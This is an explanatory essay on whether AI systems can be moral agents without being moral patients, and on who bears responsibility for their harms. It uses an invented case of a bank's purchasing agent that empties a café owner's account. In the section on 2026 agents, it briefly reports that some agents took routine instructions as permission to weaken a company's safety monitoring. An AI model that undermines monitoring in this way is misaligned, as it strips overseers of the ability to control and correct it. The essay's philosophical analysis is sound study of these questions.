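# Moral agency without moral patiency, and who is responsible for what AI systems do

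## What moral agents, moral patients and responsibility are

A moral agent is something that can act for moral reasons and be held responsible for what it does. A moral patient is something that can be wronged and is owed consideration for its own sake. An ordinary adult is both. A baby or a dog is only a patient. Someone who kicks a dog wrongs it, but a dog that steals food does nothing morally wrong. Philosophers have written a great deal about patients that are not agents. Until software began doing things that a person would be blamed for, they wrote much less about agents that are not patients.

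Some philosophers now hold that AI systems are, or could become, moral agents without being moral patients. It would then be hard to say who is responsible for the harm they do. Blame and punishment seem to require a target that can mind them, and a program that feels nothing cannot. If the system is only a tool, people are responsible, but dozens may have contributed and none may have expected the result. The underlying question is whether responsibility should depend on the ability to recognise reasons, the ability to feel, or the power to shape and stop the system.

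An invented case illustrates the question. Ines runs a café. Her bank offers a purchasing agent, a program that buys things on a customer's behalf, which runs on an AI model that a separate software company built. The software company is the developer, the bank is the deployer because it put the program into service, and Ines is the user. On a Saturday evening she types one instruction: keep the café stocked with coffee at the best price available. Overnight the program finds a supplier whose discount grows with the size of the order, and it keeps ordering until it has spent all 9,400 euros in her account. On Monday her rent payment fails.

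It later comes out that the developer's tests had shown the model overbuying to reach a discount, and that the developer had warned the bank in writing. A manager at the bank had read the warning but switched off the spending limit anyway, because customers had complained about the limit. Ines could have set her own limit but had never opened the settings page.

### Agents and patients

Software engineers use the word "agent" for programs that carry out tasks with some independence. According to *Ethics of Artificial Intelligence* (2025), several authors use the word in this undemanding sense when writing about artificial moral agents, and in that sense questions of responsibility and rights do not arise. Calling the program a "purchasing agent" therefore doesn't establish whether it has moral standing.

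The philosophical notion requires more. Brey (2014) finds three features that recur in the definitions. A moral agent can reason, judge and act with reference to right and wrong; others expect it to keep to moral standards; and it is morally responsible for its actions and accountable for their consequences. The bank manager has all three features. If Ines's two-year-old had ordered the coffee by banging on her phone, the child would have caused the same loss but would have none of them. Brey's list doesn't include feeling, which leaves room for a moral agent that cannot suffer. But if nothing can be responsible without feeling, the third feature requires it.

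### Experience, feeling and access

Most accounts of moral patients appeal to consciousness, a word with several meanings. Something is phenomenally conscious if it has any experiences at all, so that there is something it is like to be it. Sentience is the narrower capacity for experiences that feel good or bad, such as pleasure and pain. *How to Navigate Uncertainty About AI Consciousness* (McClelland, 2026) illustrates the difference with David Chalmers's Vulcan, a creature that has experiences but never pleasant or unpleasant ones. Sentientism is the view that something is a moral patient if and only if it is sentient, which implies that nobody could wrong a Vulcan. On a rival view, any experience is enough, so a Vulcan is a moral patient.

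Block (1995), in *On a confusion about a function of consciousness*, separated both of these from access consciousness. A mental state is access-conscious when its content is available for reasoning and for the rational control of action and speech. Block used the example of blindsight, which follows damage to the visual cortex. Some patients insist that they see nothing in part of their visual field, yet guess reliably whether a line there is vertical or horizontal. He then imagined a patient who learns to prompt himself, so that knowledge of the line pops into his thoughts and he can reason from it and report it, still with no visual experience. For that patient the information would be access-conscious without being phenomenally conscious. The reverse also seems possible, as when someone deep in conversation hears a deafening pneumatic drill outside for some time before noticing it.

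The café program uses its record of Ines's balance to plan and to write messages to her, which comes close to access consciousness in Block's sense. This doesn't settle whether the program experiences anything. Arguments that an AI system is a moral agent tend to draw on access, while arguments that it is a moral patient tend to draw on experience, and evidence for one is easily mistaken for evidence for the other.

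*Do bots feel bad?* (2026) separates how good and bad states feel from the effects they have on behaviour and thought. A program might have an internal state that steers it away from something, as pain steers a person, without feeling pain. On the paper's account, having a state with those effects is necessary for sentience but not sufficient.

Howells-Whitaker and Lazar (2026) argue in *Artificial Persons* that a non-sentient AI system could in principle be a full person, with valid claims on others, if it had the capacities for a sense of justice and a conception of the good. They do not think any current system has these capacities. On their view, proving that a program cannot feel would not prove that nobody can wrong it.

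### How the two classes can relate

*On the Morality of Artificial Agents* (2011), by the philosopher Luciano Floridi and the computer scientist J. W. Sanders, defines the class of moral agents, $A$, as everything that can in principle be a source of moral action, and the class of moral patients, $P$, as everything that can in principle receive it. Two such classes can be related in five ways.

| Relation | What it means | Floridi and Sanders's view of it |
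|---|---|---|
| $A = P$ | Every agent is a patient and every patient is an agent | The standard position |
| $A \subsetneq P$ | Every agent is a patient, but some patients are not agents | The nonstandard position, a serious rival |
| $P \subsetneq A$ | Every patient is an agent, but some agents are not patients | Barely credible |
| $A$ and $P$ partly overlap | Some things are both, some only agents, some only patients | Barely credible |
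| $A$ and $P$ are disjoint | Nothing is both | Possible but wholly unrealistic |

Kant is their leading example of the standard position, under which a dog is not a moral patient because it is not a moral agent. Animal and environmental ethics pushed many philosophers towards the nonstandard position, which counts the dog as a patient. If an AI system could do wrong but could not be wronged, the two classes would only partly overlap, with babies as patients only, adults as both, and the AI system as an agent only.

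Floridi and Sanders quickly dismiss partial overlap because it requires a "pure agent". They can picture such an agent only as something supernatural, like Aristotle's God, which affects the world but cannot be affected by it. They cannot see what part such a being would play in guiding human conduct.

That argument has force against gods but little against software. Anyone with the right password can alter, copy or delete the café program, so the outside world can affect it. These acts may well not *wrong* the program, though, in which case it is not a patient on the narrower definition, as something that others can wrong. Floridi and Sanders do not need the pure agent for their purposes, because they count artificial agents as patients too.

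### Kinds of responsibility

People mean different things when they ask who is responsible for Ines's loss. In the least demanding sense, they are asking what caused it. Her instruction helped to cause the loss, and so did the supplier's discount. But someone can cause a loss without being at fault. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Responsibility* gives the example of someone who flips a switch and sets off an explosion that they had no reason to expect. That person may not deserve blame for the explosion.

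In a 1996 paper, the philosopher Gary Watson described two sides of moral responsibility. As Levy summarises him in *The Good, the Bad and the Blameworthy*, an act is attributable to someone when it expresses who she is and where she stands on questions of value, and she is accountable for it when others can fairly sanction her for it.

An action can express an agent's values even when it would be unfair to hold the agent responsible for it. Susan Wolf, whose work prompted Watson's paper, imagined JoJo, a man raised by a sadistic dictator to be like him. JoJo's cruelty expresses exactly what he values, but his upbringing left him unable to see that it is wrong, and Wolf thinks it may be unfair to hold him responsible. Similarly, if training gave the café program a settled tendency to put a discount above a customer's rent, its orders express that tendency, but sanctions against it could still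 be unfair or pointless.

Shoemaker (2011), in *Attributability, Answerability, and Accountability*, adds another kind of responsibility, answerability, which concerns whether it makes sense to ask someone to justify what she did. His example is a mother who cannot stop caring for her son, a serial killer, although she judges him worthless. Her love is part of who she is, so it is attributable to her, but Shoemaker thinks asking her to justify it would be pointless.

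Smith (2012), in *Attributability, Answerability, and Accountability*, a reply that borrows Shoemaker's title, contends that answerability is the only kind of moral responsibility. People are answerable for whatever reflects their judgments about reasons, so nobody has to justify her height or heartbeat. Smith thinks the mother in Shoemaker's example does have reasons, which lie in years of shared history, but concedes that she sees no rational way to settle their disagreement over such cases. The disagreement still matters for AI. If Shoemaker is right, a program could be responsible in one sense and not in others, whereas if Smith is right, it is responsible only if it has judgments that it makes sense to ask it to defend.

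A more practical division of responsibility is useful for harm caused through technology. In *Four Responsibility Gaps with Artificial Intelligence*, Santoni de Sio and Mecacci (2021) define moral accountability as the duty to explain one's reasons and actions to others, a milder sense of the word than Watson's. They define culpability as blameworthiness for wrongdoing, based on intention, knowledge or control, and active responsibility as the forward-looking duty to prevent harm and promote shared goals. The law adds liability, a duty to pay for or repair a harm, whether or not one is to blame for it.

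Ines's case shows that one of these kinds of responsibility can easily exist without another. The manager who read the warning and removed the limit is culpable. The bank's head of customer service, who was on holiday at the time, is not culpable, but she is accountable, because Ines can rightly demand an explanation from her. If the warning had never reached the bank, perhaps nobody there would deserve blame, but a court might still make the bank refund the money, which would be liability without culpability. Conversely, a colleague who saw the manager change the setting, knew the risk and kept quiet may deserve blame without being legally liable. An engineer who joins the developer on Tuesday is not responsible for what happened on Saturday night, but she does have a forward-looking duty to help prevent it from happening again.

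### The conditions for blame: control and knowledge

Blame normally requires that a person had some control over what happened and knew, or should have known, what might follow. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Computing and Moral Responsibility* (2012) lists freedom to choose as a separate condition, but the debate about AI has mostly used two conditions, control and knowledge, and treated freedom as part of control.

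Harry Frankfurt's 1969 example suggests that a person can have the control needed for responsibility without being able to do otherwise. Jones decides by himself to do something that Black also wants him to do. Black would interfere with Jones's thinking if he wavered, but Jones never wavers, so Black does nothing. Jones could not have done otherwise, yet he seems responsible.

John Martin Fischer and Mark Ravizza therefore replaced the ability to do otherwise with what they call guidance control. Under this test, the process that produced the action must be the person's own and must respond to reasons. A hypnotised man fails because he would do the same thing whatever reasons anyone gave him. The responses must also form an intelligible pattern and take in some moral reasons. The café program responds very precisely to prices, but it lacks guidance control if no moral consideration, such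 as the rent being due in the morning, could have made it stop.

The people in the case did nothing on Saturday night, so their responsibility must come from something they did earlier. According to a principle of Carolina Sartorio's, someone who is responsible for one thing is also responsible for what it causes, provided the knowledge condition holds. The manager is responsible for removing the limit, removing it allowed the account to empty, and he had read that this could happen. Ines also had some control, since she could have set a limit, but nobody had told her that the program might spend down to the last cent to get a discount.

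What a person should have known changes with experience. In the early days of the internet, a programmer released a computer worm, a program that copies itself, and it spread much faster than he expected. The computer ethicist Batya Friedman asked whether he had really been negligent, given how new such programs were, but nobody would accept that excuse today. Each reported failure of a purchasing agent likewise makes the next one easier for developers and deployers to foresee. If nobody could have foreseen or prevented what the program did, philosophers call the result a responsibility gap, a harm for which someone should answer although nobody meets the conditions for responsibility.

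A person who fails one of these conditions has an excuse for a particular act. Babies and dogs are exempt altogether, because nobody can reasonably demand moral conduct of them. P. F. Strawson's 1962 essay "Freedom and Resentment" shaped most later work on blame. He thought that people regard the exempt as something "to be managed or handled or cured or trained", which is how engineers already treat a faulty program.

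Some philosophers go further and hold that practices of blame settle who is responsible, while others hold that blame is right only if the target already has the necessary capacities. Oimann and Tollon, in *Responsibility Gaps and Technology*, trace much of the disagreement about AI to this older one. They also note a problem for the practice-based view: if most people started to blame young children, it would be absurd to conclude that the children had become responsible. Defenders reply that blame must also be a fitting response to its target, so customers shouting at a purchasing agent does not by itself show that the agent is responsible.

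### Three standards and the decisions ahead

There are three competing standards for assigning responsibility. The capability standard assigns it to whatever can recognise and act on the relevant reasons. The sentience standard limits it to beings that can feel. The design control standard assigns it to those who shape the system, deploy it or can stop it.

To place responsibility for the emptied account, someone has to decide, in roughly this order:

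1. whether the program acted or people only used it;
2. whether a moral agent must be able to feel;
3. whether others must owe a moral agent anything;
4. whether there is a real gap if nobody seems to meet the conditions for blame;
5. which people had control, and over what;
6. whether it makes sense to blame or punish the program itself;
7. whether the developer, the deployer or the user must pay;
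8. whether the law should give the program legal personality, the status of holding rights and duties that companies already have.

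## Deciding whether the system acted or was only used

Ines's bank could say that the program spent her money on Saturday night, or that people spent it using the program, as a shopper uses a card machine. If people only used the program, every question about blame is about them. If the program acted, its conduct, which perhaps nobody chose, also needs explaining.

The best-known case for treating programs as agents, and even as moral agents, is Floridi and Sanders's *On the Morality of Artificial Agents* (2004). It tries to decide whether a program is an agent without asking whether it has a mind.

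### Levels of abstraction

Floridi and Sanders start from the fact that people describe the same thing in different ways. Of three people talking about a car, one might mention its alarm and single previous owner, another its replacement engine and worn leather, and an economist its fuel consumption and resale value. Floridi and Sanders call each such feature an observable. A level of abstraction is a finite set of observables, each with a defined range of possible values. They argue that whether something is an agent depends on the level at which someone describes it. They deny that this makes all descriptions equally good, because people can compare levels and ask which one suits their purpose.

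At the crudest level, an agent is anything that has an effect on its surroundings, which would make an earthquake an agent. Floridi and Sanders therefore add three criteria:

- **Interactivity:** the thing and its environment can act on each other.
- **Autonomy:** it can change its state without responding directly to anything outside it. Philosophers usually mean much more than this by the word.
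- **Adaptability:** its interactions can change the rules by which it changes state, so that it seems to learn from experience.

A thermostat that adjusts the heating to suit the condition of hospital patients is interactive, but it is neither autonomous nor adaptive. It would be an agent if it had software that let it act unprompted and revise its own criteria.

Their most detailed example is Menace, a machine that plays noughts and crosses, which Donald Michie described in 1961. Michie built it from about 300 matchboxes, one for each position the machine could face, and filled them with coloured beads that stood for the possible moves. To make a move, the operator draws a bead at random from the box for the current position. After a loss, the operator removes the beads drawn during the game. After a draw, the operator puts back two beads of the same colour for each one drawn, and after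 a win, four.

A box holds two green beads and two white ones, so the machine plays green half the time. After it plays green and wins, the box holds five green beads and two white, and the chance of green rises to $5/7$, or about 71%. Later it plays white from that box and loses on two occasions, which leaves no white beads, and from then on it always plays green. Whether this machine is an agent depends on how much of it the observer can see.

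| What the observer sees | Interactive | Autonomous | Adaptive | Agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A single game | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| A long run of games | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| The games, the boxes and the operator's instructions | Yes | Yes | No | No |

Over many games, the machine stops losing, so its way of choosing moves appears to change. Someone who can look into the boxes sees that it has always followed the same rule, which is to draw a bead at random and then adjust the beads. Only the number of beads has changed, and that is part of the machine's state.

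The café program is similar. Ines sees her instruction, the orders and her balance. Over several weeks she might see the program change how it buys as it comes across new suppliers, so at her level it is an agent. An engineer who could see every number inside the model and every note the program keeps could describe it as one fixed calculation that turns inputs into orders. At that level it is not adaptive, so it is not an agent.

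The engineer's description is more complete, but that doesn't make it the right one for assigning responsibility. Fritz, Brandt and colleagues (2020) point out in *Moral agency without responsibility?* that people can in principle inspect every number in a large neural network and still be unable to understand what it will do. A complete enough description of Ines's brain might reveal fixed rules too. Floridi and Sanders leave open whether science could ever model a person that way, but if it could, she would also fail the adaptability test at that level. So failing it at the lowest level can't be enough to make something a mere tool.

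### Morality as a threshold

Floridi and Sanders count an agent as a moral agent if it is capable of actions that cause moral good or evil. They imagine watching a hospital through a security camera. H and W both monitor a patient, make flexible decisions and revise their methods based on what has worked. H kills the patient and W cures her. One is a human being and the other is artificial, but a viewer cannot tell which from the footage, so Floridi and Sanders conclude that both are moral agents.

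They then define good and bad agents by a threshold. Someone chooses a function that turns the observables into a number, and people agree on the largest acceptable value, called the tolerance. The agent is morally good if the number never exceeds the tolerance and evil if it ever does. For a mail filter, the function could be the share of messages that it sorts wrongly:

$$f = \frac{b + p}{n}$$

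The filter's score is $(b + p)/n$, where $b$ is the number of messages it wrongly blocks, $p$ the number it wrongly lets through and $n$ the total. Suppose the tolerance is 2%. In one week the filter handles 1,000 messages, wrongly blocking 12 and wrongly delivering 5. Its score is 1.7%, so by this measure it is good. The next week it wrongly blocks 21 and wrongly delivers 5 out of another 1,000. Its score is 2.6%, so it is now evil.

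The arithmetic is exact, but people made the moral judgments beforehand, when they decided what to count and how much of it to tolerate. This function treats all 12 blocked messages alike, even if one was a final notice from Ines's landlord and the rest were newsletters. The spending limit on the café program was the same kind of tolerance, and a manager at the bank switched it off.

### Accountable but not responsible

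Floridi and Sanders expect critics to reply that a program has no goals, intentions or freedom. They answer that many programs do pursue goals. They also argue that nobody can observe intentions directly, even in people, and that intentions matter only when someone asks about responsibility. As for freedom, they argue that an adaptive program could have acted differently had it chosen differently.

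They take one further objection more seriously, which is that nobody can hold a program responsible. They agree that praising or blaming a program would be ridiculous, but they separate accountability from responsibility. An agent is *accountable* for a good or bad result if it is the source of that result, and *responsible* only if it also had the right intentions or other mental states. Their sense of accountability leaves out the duty to explain oneself, which the ordinary sense includes. A search-and-rescue dog that finds a lost child is the source of something good, although for the dog it is a game. Oedipus was the source of his father's death, although he had tried to avoid killing him.

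On this view the café program is accountable for the emptied account, and nobody has to show that it meant any harm. Floridi and Sanders propose a scale of responses to harmful programs: monitor and modify them, disconnect them from other systems, or delete them without a backup. They compare this to building higher banks along a river that floods, which nobody would call punishment. They also think that holding programs accountable can end a fruitless search for a guilty individual, since teams write software, managers set its requirements, parts of it come from elsewhere, and other people maintain it for years. But they hold that people who create artificial agents have a special responsibility for what they make.

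Floridi separates moral agency from having a mind, but not from being a moral patient. In his wider theory, Information Ethics, everything that exists, including a program, is an information object with some worth of its own, however small and easily outweighed. Brey (2008), in *Do We Have Moral Duties Towards Information Objects?*, finds no good argument for this. People respect a flag or a friend's keepsake because of what it means to someone, which doesn't show that it has worth in itself. He adds that the theory, taken alone, gives a human being no more worth than a vat of toxic waste. Someone who keeps the three criteria for agency and drops the wider theory could still conclude that a program is an agent but not a patient.

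### Moor's four kinds of ethical agent

A test that puts a mail filter and a surgeon in the same class is too coarse for most purposes. Philosophy Now's *Four Kinds of Ethical Robots* describes four finer classes proposed by the philosopher James Moor. An ethical impact agent is anything whose actions have ethical consequences, such as a toaster that burns someone's hand. An implicit ethical agent has automatic responses that its designers built in for ethical reasons, such as a toaster with a light that warns when it is too hot to touch. An explicit ethical agent has general principles, or behaves as if it had them, and interprets them to fit different situations. A full ethical agent also has consciousness, intentionality and free will, as an ordinary adult does.

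Moor allows that one system can be several kinds of agent at once, and that the difference between implicit and explicit agents may be a matter of degree.

The café program was an implicit ethical agent until the manager removed its spending limit. A current AI model can write several sensible pages on what a purchasing agent owes its customer, so the program might still look like an explicit agent, but none of those principles affected Saturday night's orders. To place a system on Moor's scale, an investigator needs to know whether the principles it can state change what it does.

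### Do programs only carry their makers' intentions?

Deborah Johnson thinks computers are part of morality without being moral agents. *Computer systems* (Johnson 2006) adopts a traditional account on which an action requires five things: an agent with certain mental states, an outward bodily event, a causal connection between the two, an effect, and a patient whom the effect can help or harm. She thinks computers plausibly meet the last four conditions but fail the first, because the mental states must include an "intending to act", which arises from the agent's freedom. In her example, John and Jack have the same beliefs and desires about Mary, but only John forms the intending to act, and he shoots her. Some programs are unpredictable, but Johnson sees no way of knowing whether their unpredictability is anything like human freedom.

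This part of Johnson's argument will not persuade those who accept Fischer and Ravizza's idea of guidance control. They ask whether the process behind an action responds to reasons, including moral ones, and do not require the freedom that Johnson herself calls somewhat mysterious.

Johnson's account of artefacts is harder to dismiss. Programs differ from avalanches because people make and use them for a purpose. If a landmine kills a child years after a war, neither its designer nor the soldier who laid it meant to kill that child, yet their intentions explain why the mine was there and why it exploded. Johnson thinks the same holds for a program that plants worms in vulnerable computers and learns to do it better. "Even when it learns, it learns as it was programmed to learn," she writes. If its designer and user cannot foresee what it will do, they are taking a risk. She wants moral evaluation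 to cover the designer, the artefact and the user together.

The landmine is a poor model for the café program, though. A mine that explodes under pressure does what its designer wanted. Nobody at the software company wanted the program to empty customers' accounts, and its engineers discovered that tendency only when they tested for it. The company released a product with a known fault rather than passing on an intention to overbuy. Johnson's point about risk therefore fits this case better than her point about intentions, and it is enough to keep the developer and the bank under scrutiny.

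Grodzinsky, Miller and Wolf (2008), in *Ethics of Designing Artificial Agents*, use Floridi and Sanders's own method to argue against them, comparing what the user sees with what the designer sees. They imagine a program controlled by a table. If the program cannot modify the table, the designer can see how it differs from a human being, and they conclude that it is not a moral agent and that the designer is fully responsible for what it does. They argue that even if the program could rewrite the whole table, and so met Floridi and Sanders's conditions, the designer would keep strong responsibility. Johnson and Miller (2008), in *Un-making artificial moral agents*, likewise object to treating computers as independent of the people who design them.

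The numbers in a model like the café program's usually stay fixed while it runs, so it resembles a program with an unmodifiable table. But no designer can read a table of that size and foresee an order for 9,400 euros' worth of coffee. Building such a program therefore doesn't seem enough to make someone fully responsible for every result. Strong responsibility for releasing it is much easier to defend, and is compatible with saying that the program acted, just as someone who trains a dog to attack is responsible when the dog bites.

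Fritz and colleagues would stop using the word "agent" for machines. They discuss a program that Amazon developed to rate job applicants and later abandoned, which marked down résumés containing the word "women's" and graduates of two women's colleges. To someone who sees only the résumés going in and the ratings coming out, the program meets Floridi and Sanders's criteria for agency, and because it discriminates, it also counts as a moral agent. Fritz and colleagues list eight candidates for responsibility when such a system does harm: the system itself, its users, the managers, the organisation, the data scientists, the people who supplied the training data, the software engineers and the developers of the underlying algorithm. They argue that calling the system a moral agent doesn't help choose among them. Avalanches and falling roof tiles also hurt people, and nobody calls them moral.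 Engineers can repair or switch off a bad program without calling it a moral agent. And because Floridi and Sanders's level of abstraction leaves out intentions, using it excuses people from responsibility too early.

The avalanche is a weak comparison because an avalanche doesn't adapt, so it isn't an agent by Floridi and Sanders's criteria. The point about repairs is better, because calling a program accountable adds little to saying that it caused the harm and needs fixing, and the word "moral" can suggest much more. Fritz and colleagues suggest "factor" or "cause" instead, and Brey, in his 2014 paper, uses "moral factor" for anything with moral implications in a network of people and things. Fritz and colleagues also reject a compromise from the philosopher Peter-Paul Verbeek, who holds that moral agency belongs only to people and technology in combination. They object that responsibility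 could then no longer attach to any one person.

### Do the agents of 2026 really act?

Formosa, Hipólito and Montefiore (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence (AI) and the Relationship between Agency, Autonomy, and Moral Patiency*, set stricter conditions than Floridi and Sanders but do not require consciousness for the most basic kind of agency. Basic agency is the ability to pursue goals while responding to an environment. A bacterium that swims towards nutrients and away from toxins has it. Autonomous agency also requires values of one's own, the ability to examine and revise them, and a decent range of options. They borrow Joseph Raz's example of a man stuck in a pit who can drink a drop of water now or later. He has a choice but little control over his own life. Moral agency, on the standard view they describe, requires rational deliberation and a grasp of moral concepts.

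They conclude that current AI systems lack even basic agency, because these systems pursue objectives that people fixed in advance, react to prompts without learning from what happens, and have no body through which to engage with the world.

Much of this fits the chatbots of a few years ago better than the agents of 2026. These agents often complete software tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more. They try an approach, read the error message, try something else and keep notes that affect what they do later. They can also pursue aims that people did not set for them. OpenAI reported in October 2026 that some of its agents had taken routine instructions as permission to weaken the company's safety monitoring.

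The numbers inside the model usually don't change while it works, but a bacterium swimming towards sugar is also following chemistry it inherited, and evolution gave it its goal. If goals that come from outside disqualify the program, they disqualify the bacterium too. Formosa and colleagues could reply that the bacterium is at least trying to keep itself alive, while nothing is at stake for the program if the café runs out of coffee. That difference bears on whether the goal matters to the program, but a thing can pursue a goal that doesn't matter to it. The program also lacks a body, but Formosa and colleagues suggest that the ability to sense and respond to an environment might be enough for a limited kind of moral agency, and the program responds to suppliers' prices and places orders that cost real money.

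Their doubts about autonomy have held up better. An AI model can criticise its own values when someone asks it to, but it got them from training and normally has no way to change them. Formosa and colleagues compare such systems to people whose values come from an oppressive upbringing. That comparison is a reason not to call the systems tools, because such people still act. JoJo, the dictator's son, had no say in what he came to value, and that may excuse his cruelty, but he still acts. The café program also acted in the basic sense, though it showed no sign of autonomy or a capacity for moral deliberation. Formosa and colleagues leave open that a future system might deliberate well enough, across many unfamiliar cases, to be a limited moral agent without being conscious.

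### Two ways to get this wrong

Suppose the bank tells Ines that its purchasing agent placed the orders on its own initiative. That may be accurate, but it leaves out the manager who read the warning and removed the limit. The word "agent" makes the omission easier because AI researchers often use it without implying any serious moral responsibility, as Facal (2026) observes in a report on a symposium, *Comparative Perspectives on Agency*. *Delegated agency and moral responsibility in artificial intelligence* argues that the ethical failures people attribute to AI are best understood as failures of governance, which start with human design choices. Johnson adds the longer-term danger that people who see machines as independent agents may come to think that technology develops by a logic of its own, and stop trying to steer it.

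The bank could also write that the program is only a tool and did what Ines told it. This suggests she is responsible, because she is the only person who gave an instruction that evening. But nobody wanted 9,400 euros' worth of coffee, so people may put the loss down to bad luck. The bank's account leaves out the program's habit of chasing discounts, so the habit stays in the model, and the developer's other customers will run into it. Unlike a card machine, the program finds suppliers and decides how much to order, so someone needs to ask why it bought the coffee. To understand Ines's loss, an investigator would need the program's record of its orders that night as well as the bank's record of who switched off the limit.

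## Deciding whether a moral agent must be able to feel

The café program acted on Saturday night, but only in the basic sense in which a bacterium acts. Ines could hold the program responsible only if it were a moral agent, and many philosophers think a moral agent must be able to feel. If they are right, an investigator can skip the question of how well the program reasons about right and wrong and look at the people involved. Otherwise, the investigator has to find out what the program is capable of.

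Véliz (2021), in *Moral zombies*, defends the sentience standard, and Semler (2025), in *Moral Agency without Consciousness*, defends something close to the capability standard. Sentience requires phenomenal consciousness, so if Semler is right that a moral agent doesn't need phenomenal consciousness, it doesn't need sentience either. Véliz's requirement is stricter than requiring consciousness alone, because it excludes Chalmers's Vulcan, which is conscious but feels no pleasure or pain.

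### The case for feeling

Philosophers of mind use the word "zombie" for an imaginary creature that is physically identical to a human being and behaves the same way, but has no experiences. Véliz's moral zombie behaves like a moral agent but feels nothing. It gives to charity and betrays its friends without empathy or guilt. She grants that people can imagine such a creature and that it could do great good or harm, as a hurricane can, but she denies that it would be a moral agent. She thinks algorithms are partial moral zombies, because they already replace people in decisions such as whom to hire.

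To show what the zombie lacks, Véliz goes through eight meanings of "autonomy" that the philosopher Nomy Arpaly identified, and sets six of them aside.

| Meaning of "autonomy" | Why it doesn't identify moral agents |
|---|---|
| Getting by without help | A tornado needs no help either |
| Thinking independently | A chess computer can do this |
| Having a right to run one's own life | The right protects those who are already moral agents |
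| Being true to oneself | Someone who copies others out of self-doubt is still a moral agent |
| Identifying with what one does | So is a calm person who screams at a partner once, out of character |
| Living up to a heroic ideal | Most competent adults would fail |

That leaves governing oneself and responding to reasons, and Véliz thinks the first requires the second. Her example is a robot that offers to carry a struggling person's shopping. The struggle would give a human helper a reason to help. She argues that it only triggers an instruction in the robot, because the robot doesn't want to relieve anyone's arms and doesn't know what aching arms feel like.

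Her argument has four steps:

1. A moral agent must be able to act for moral reasons.
2. A fact is a reason for an agent only if it matters to that agent.
3. Nothing matters to a thing that cannot feel.
4. So a thing that cannot feel cannot be a moral agent.

In Véliz's argument, feeling gives an agent knowledge, because someone who has felt pain knows what inflicting it means. It also gives the agent a motive. On this second point Véliz follows David Hume, who thought that beliefs alone never move anyone to act morally.

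Himma's *Artificial Agency, Consciousness, and the Criteria for Moral Agency* starts from a more traditional definition. A moral agent must choose its acts freely, which rules out a man injected with a drug that makes him helplessly angry. It must also know right from wrong, which takes four abilities: using moral concepts, grasping basic principles, picking out the facts that make a principle relevant, and applying the principle correctly in clear cases. Himma thinks all this requires consciousness, because nothing can deliberate or understand without it.

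Himma's list does not obviously show that a moral agent must be able to feel. Deliberation needs access consciousness, in Block's sense, but a program might have that without any experiences. Himma also argues that praise and censure are rational only towards beings that can feel pride or shame. But this concerns how others should treat an agent, so it bears more on whether anyone can sensibly blame a program than on what the program can do.

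The philosopher Neil Levy uses zombies to reach the opposite conclusion from Véliz. In *Equal Rights for Zombies?*, Madva (2019) sets out Levy's argument. Zombies have no experiences, but they can do everything people can do, including deliberating and controlling themselves. People can do whatever is sufficient for moral responsibility, so zombies can too, and responsibility does not require experience. Madva objects that this assumes the point in dispute. Anyone who thinks that being responsible involves feeling resentment, gratitude or guilt will deny that zombies can do everything people can do. Since Véliz and Levy draw opposite conclusions from much the same imagined creature, it can't settle whether responsibility requires experience.

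Semler's method is slower and more informative. She imagines philosophers helping engineers build a moral robot that can have any capacity except consciousness. She then asks whether each capacity a moral agent needs depends on experience.

### Acting and having moral concepts

On the standard theory, an event is an intentional action if beliefs, desires and intentions cause it in the right way. Semler argues that none of these has to feel like anything. For example, Kaitlyn relies on her belief that Switzerland is a country when she packs her passport for Zurich, but no feeling comes with holding that belief. Thea wants a marker to write on a whiteboard, but she doesn't crave it. If getting what one wants causes pleasure, that pleasure cannot be the wanting itself, which counts against theories that tie desire to pleasure. An intention is largely a plan for reaching a goal, and having one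 requires no feeling either.

This is the strongest part of Semler's case, although Kaitlyn and Thea do have experiences at other times. A critic could say that Kaitlyn's belief counts as a belief only because she can become aware of it. The leading theories of belief don't require this, so the critic would have to argue for it.

Toddlers act, but they are not moral agents because they lack moral concepts. For Semler, having a concept means being able to use it accurately and flexibly. For example, someone who can think that dogs are cute and cats are scary should also be able to think that cats are cute and dogs are scary. Having moral concepts plausibly includes being able to tell moral rules, such as the rule against breaking promises, from conventions, such as shaking hands with the right hand.

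A person can know that sandpaper is rough without having touched it. Pain is a harder case, because feeling it seems central to knowing what it is. Semler replies that people also have a third-person concept of pain, which they use whenever they think about someone else's. An agent with only that concept would know that people in pain want it to stop, that causing pain is bad, and how pain changes what people do. She thinks this is enough for the agent to know its obligations and meet them.

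Raffaele Rodogno disagrees. In a 2016 chapter that Semler discusses, he argues that nobody can use the concept of moral wrongness correctly without mastering when certain emotions are justified. He compares the concept of wrongness to the concept of red. A blind woman with a device that identified the light frequency of everything she touched could draw most of the conclusions about colour that sighted people draw. But Rodogno thinks she could not grasp the links between colours and moods, because those depend on how the colours look.

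Semler gives three replies. First, Rodogno sets the bar too high, because someone can miss some of the inferences and still have the concept. In Frank Jackson's thought experiment, Mary knows every physical fact about colour but has spent her life in a black-and-white room. Philosophers argue about whether she learns anything when she first sees red, but they take it for granted that she already had the concept of red. Second, the blind woman can learn that blue calms people, and could guess that red suggests anger because fire and blood are red. Third, nobody is entitled to assume that a system without emotions would misuse the word "wrong".

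The third reply is the most useful in practice, because people can look for misuse. But the blind woman knows that blue is calming only because sighted people have found it so, and a program likewise gets its knowledge of pain from people who have felt it. This dependence on others doesn't seem to matter for questions of responsibility, since a pharmacist who knows only from a textbook that a drug is lethal is still culpable if he hands it to a child.

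### Responding to moral reasons

Semler's next example is Aleks, who can take a quick route home and injure a bystander, or take a longer one and injure nobody. To respond to moral reasons, he has to notice that someone would get hurt, count that against the quick route, and let it change his decision. If the facts were different, his decision should be able to differ too.

Véliz thinks a zombie, a being that feels nothing, cannot count someone's injury as a reason to act. Suppose a woman asks a zombie to stop standing on her foot because it hurts, and the zombie moves. Véliz finds it unclear whether a zombie that has never felt pain moved for the reason the woman gave. In Véliz's view, an agent must "*feel* the pull of reason". Semler replies that an agent has acted for a moral reason if it believes that helping a stranger is right, wants to do what is right and therefore helps, whether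 or not it felt anything.

Semler accepts that people usually feel such a pull and that it makes them quicker and better at seeing what to do. But people also make moral decisions when they feel nothing, or when their feelings point the wrong way. She cites Ronald Arkin, who has argued that unmanned weapons might behave more ethically than soldiers because they feel neither fear nor frustration. That example is weaker than it seems, since such weapons feel no pity either. Her other cases show that a person can sometimes make moral decisions without the feeling, but not that something that had never felt anything would have learned to weigh reasons.

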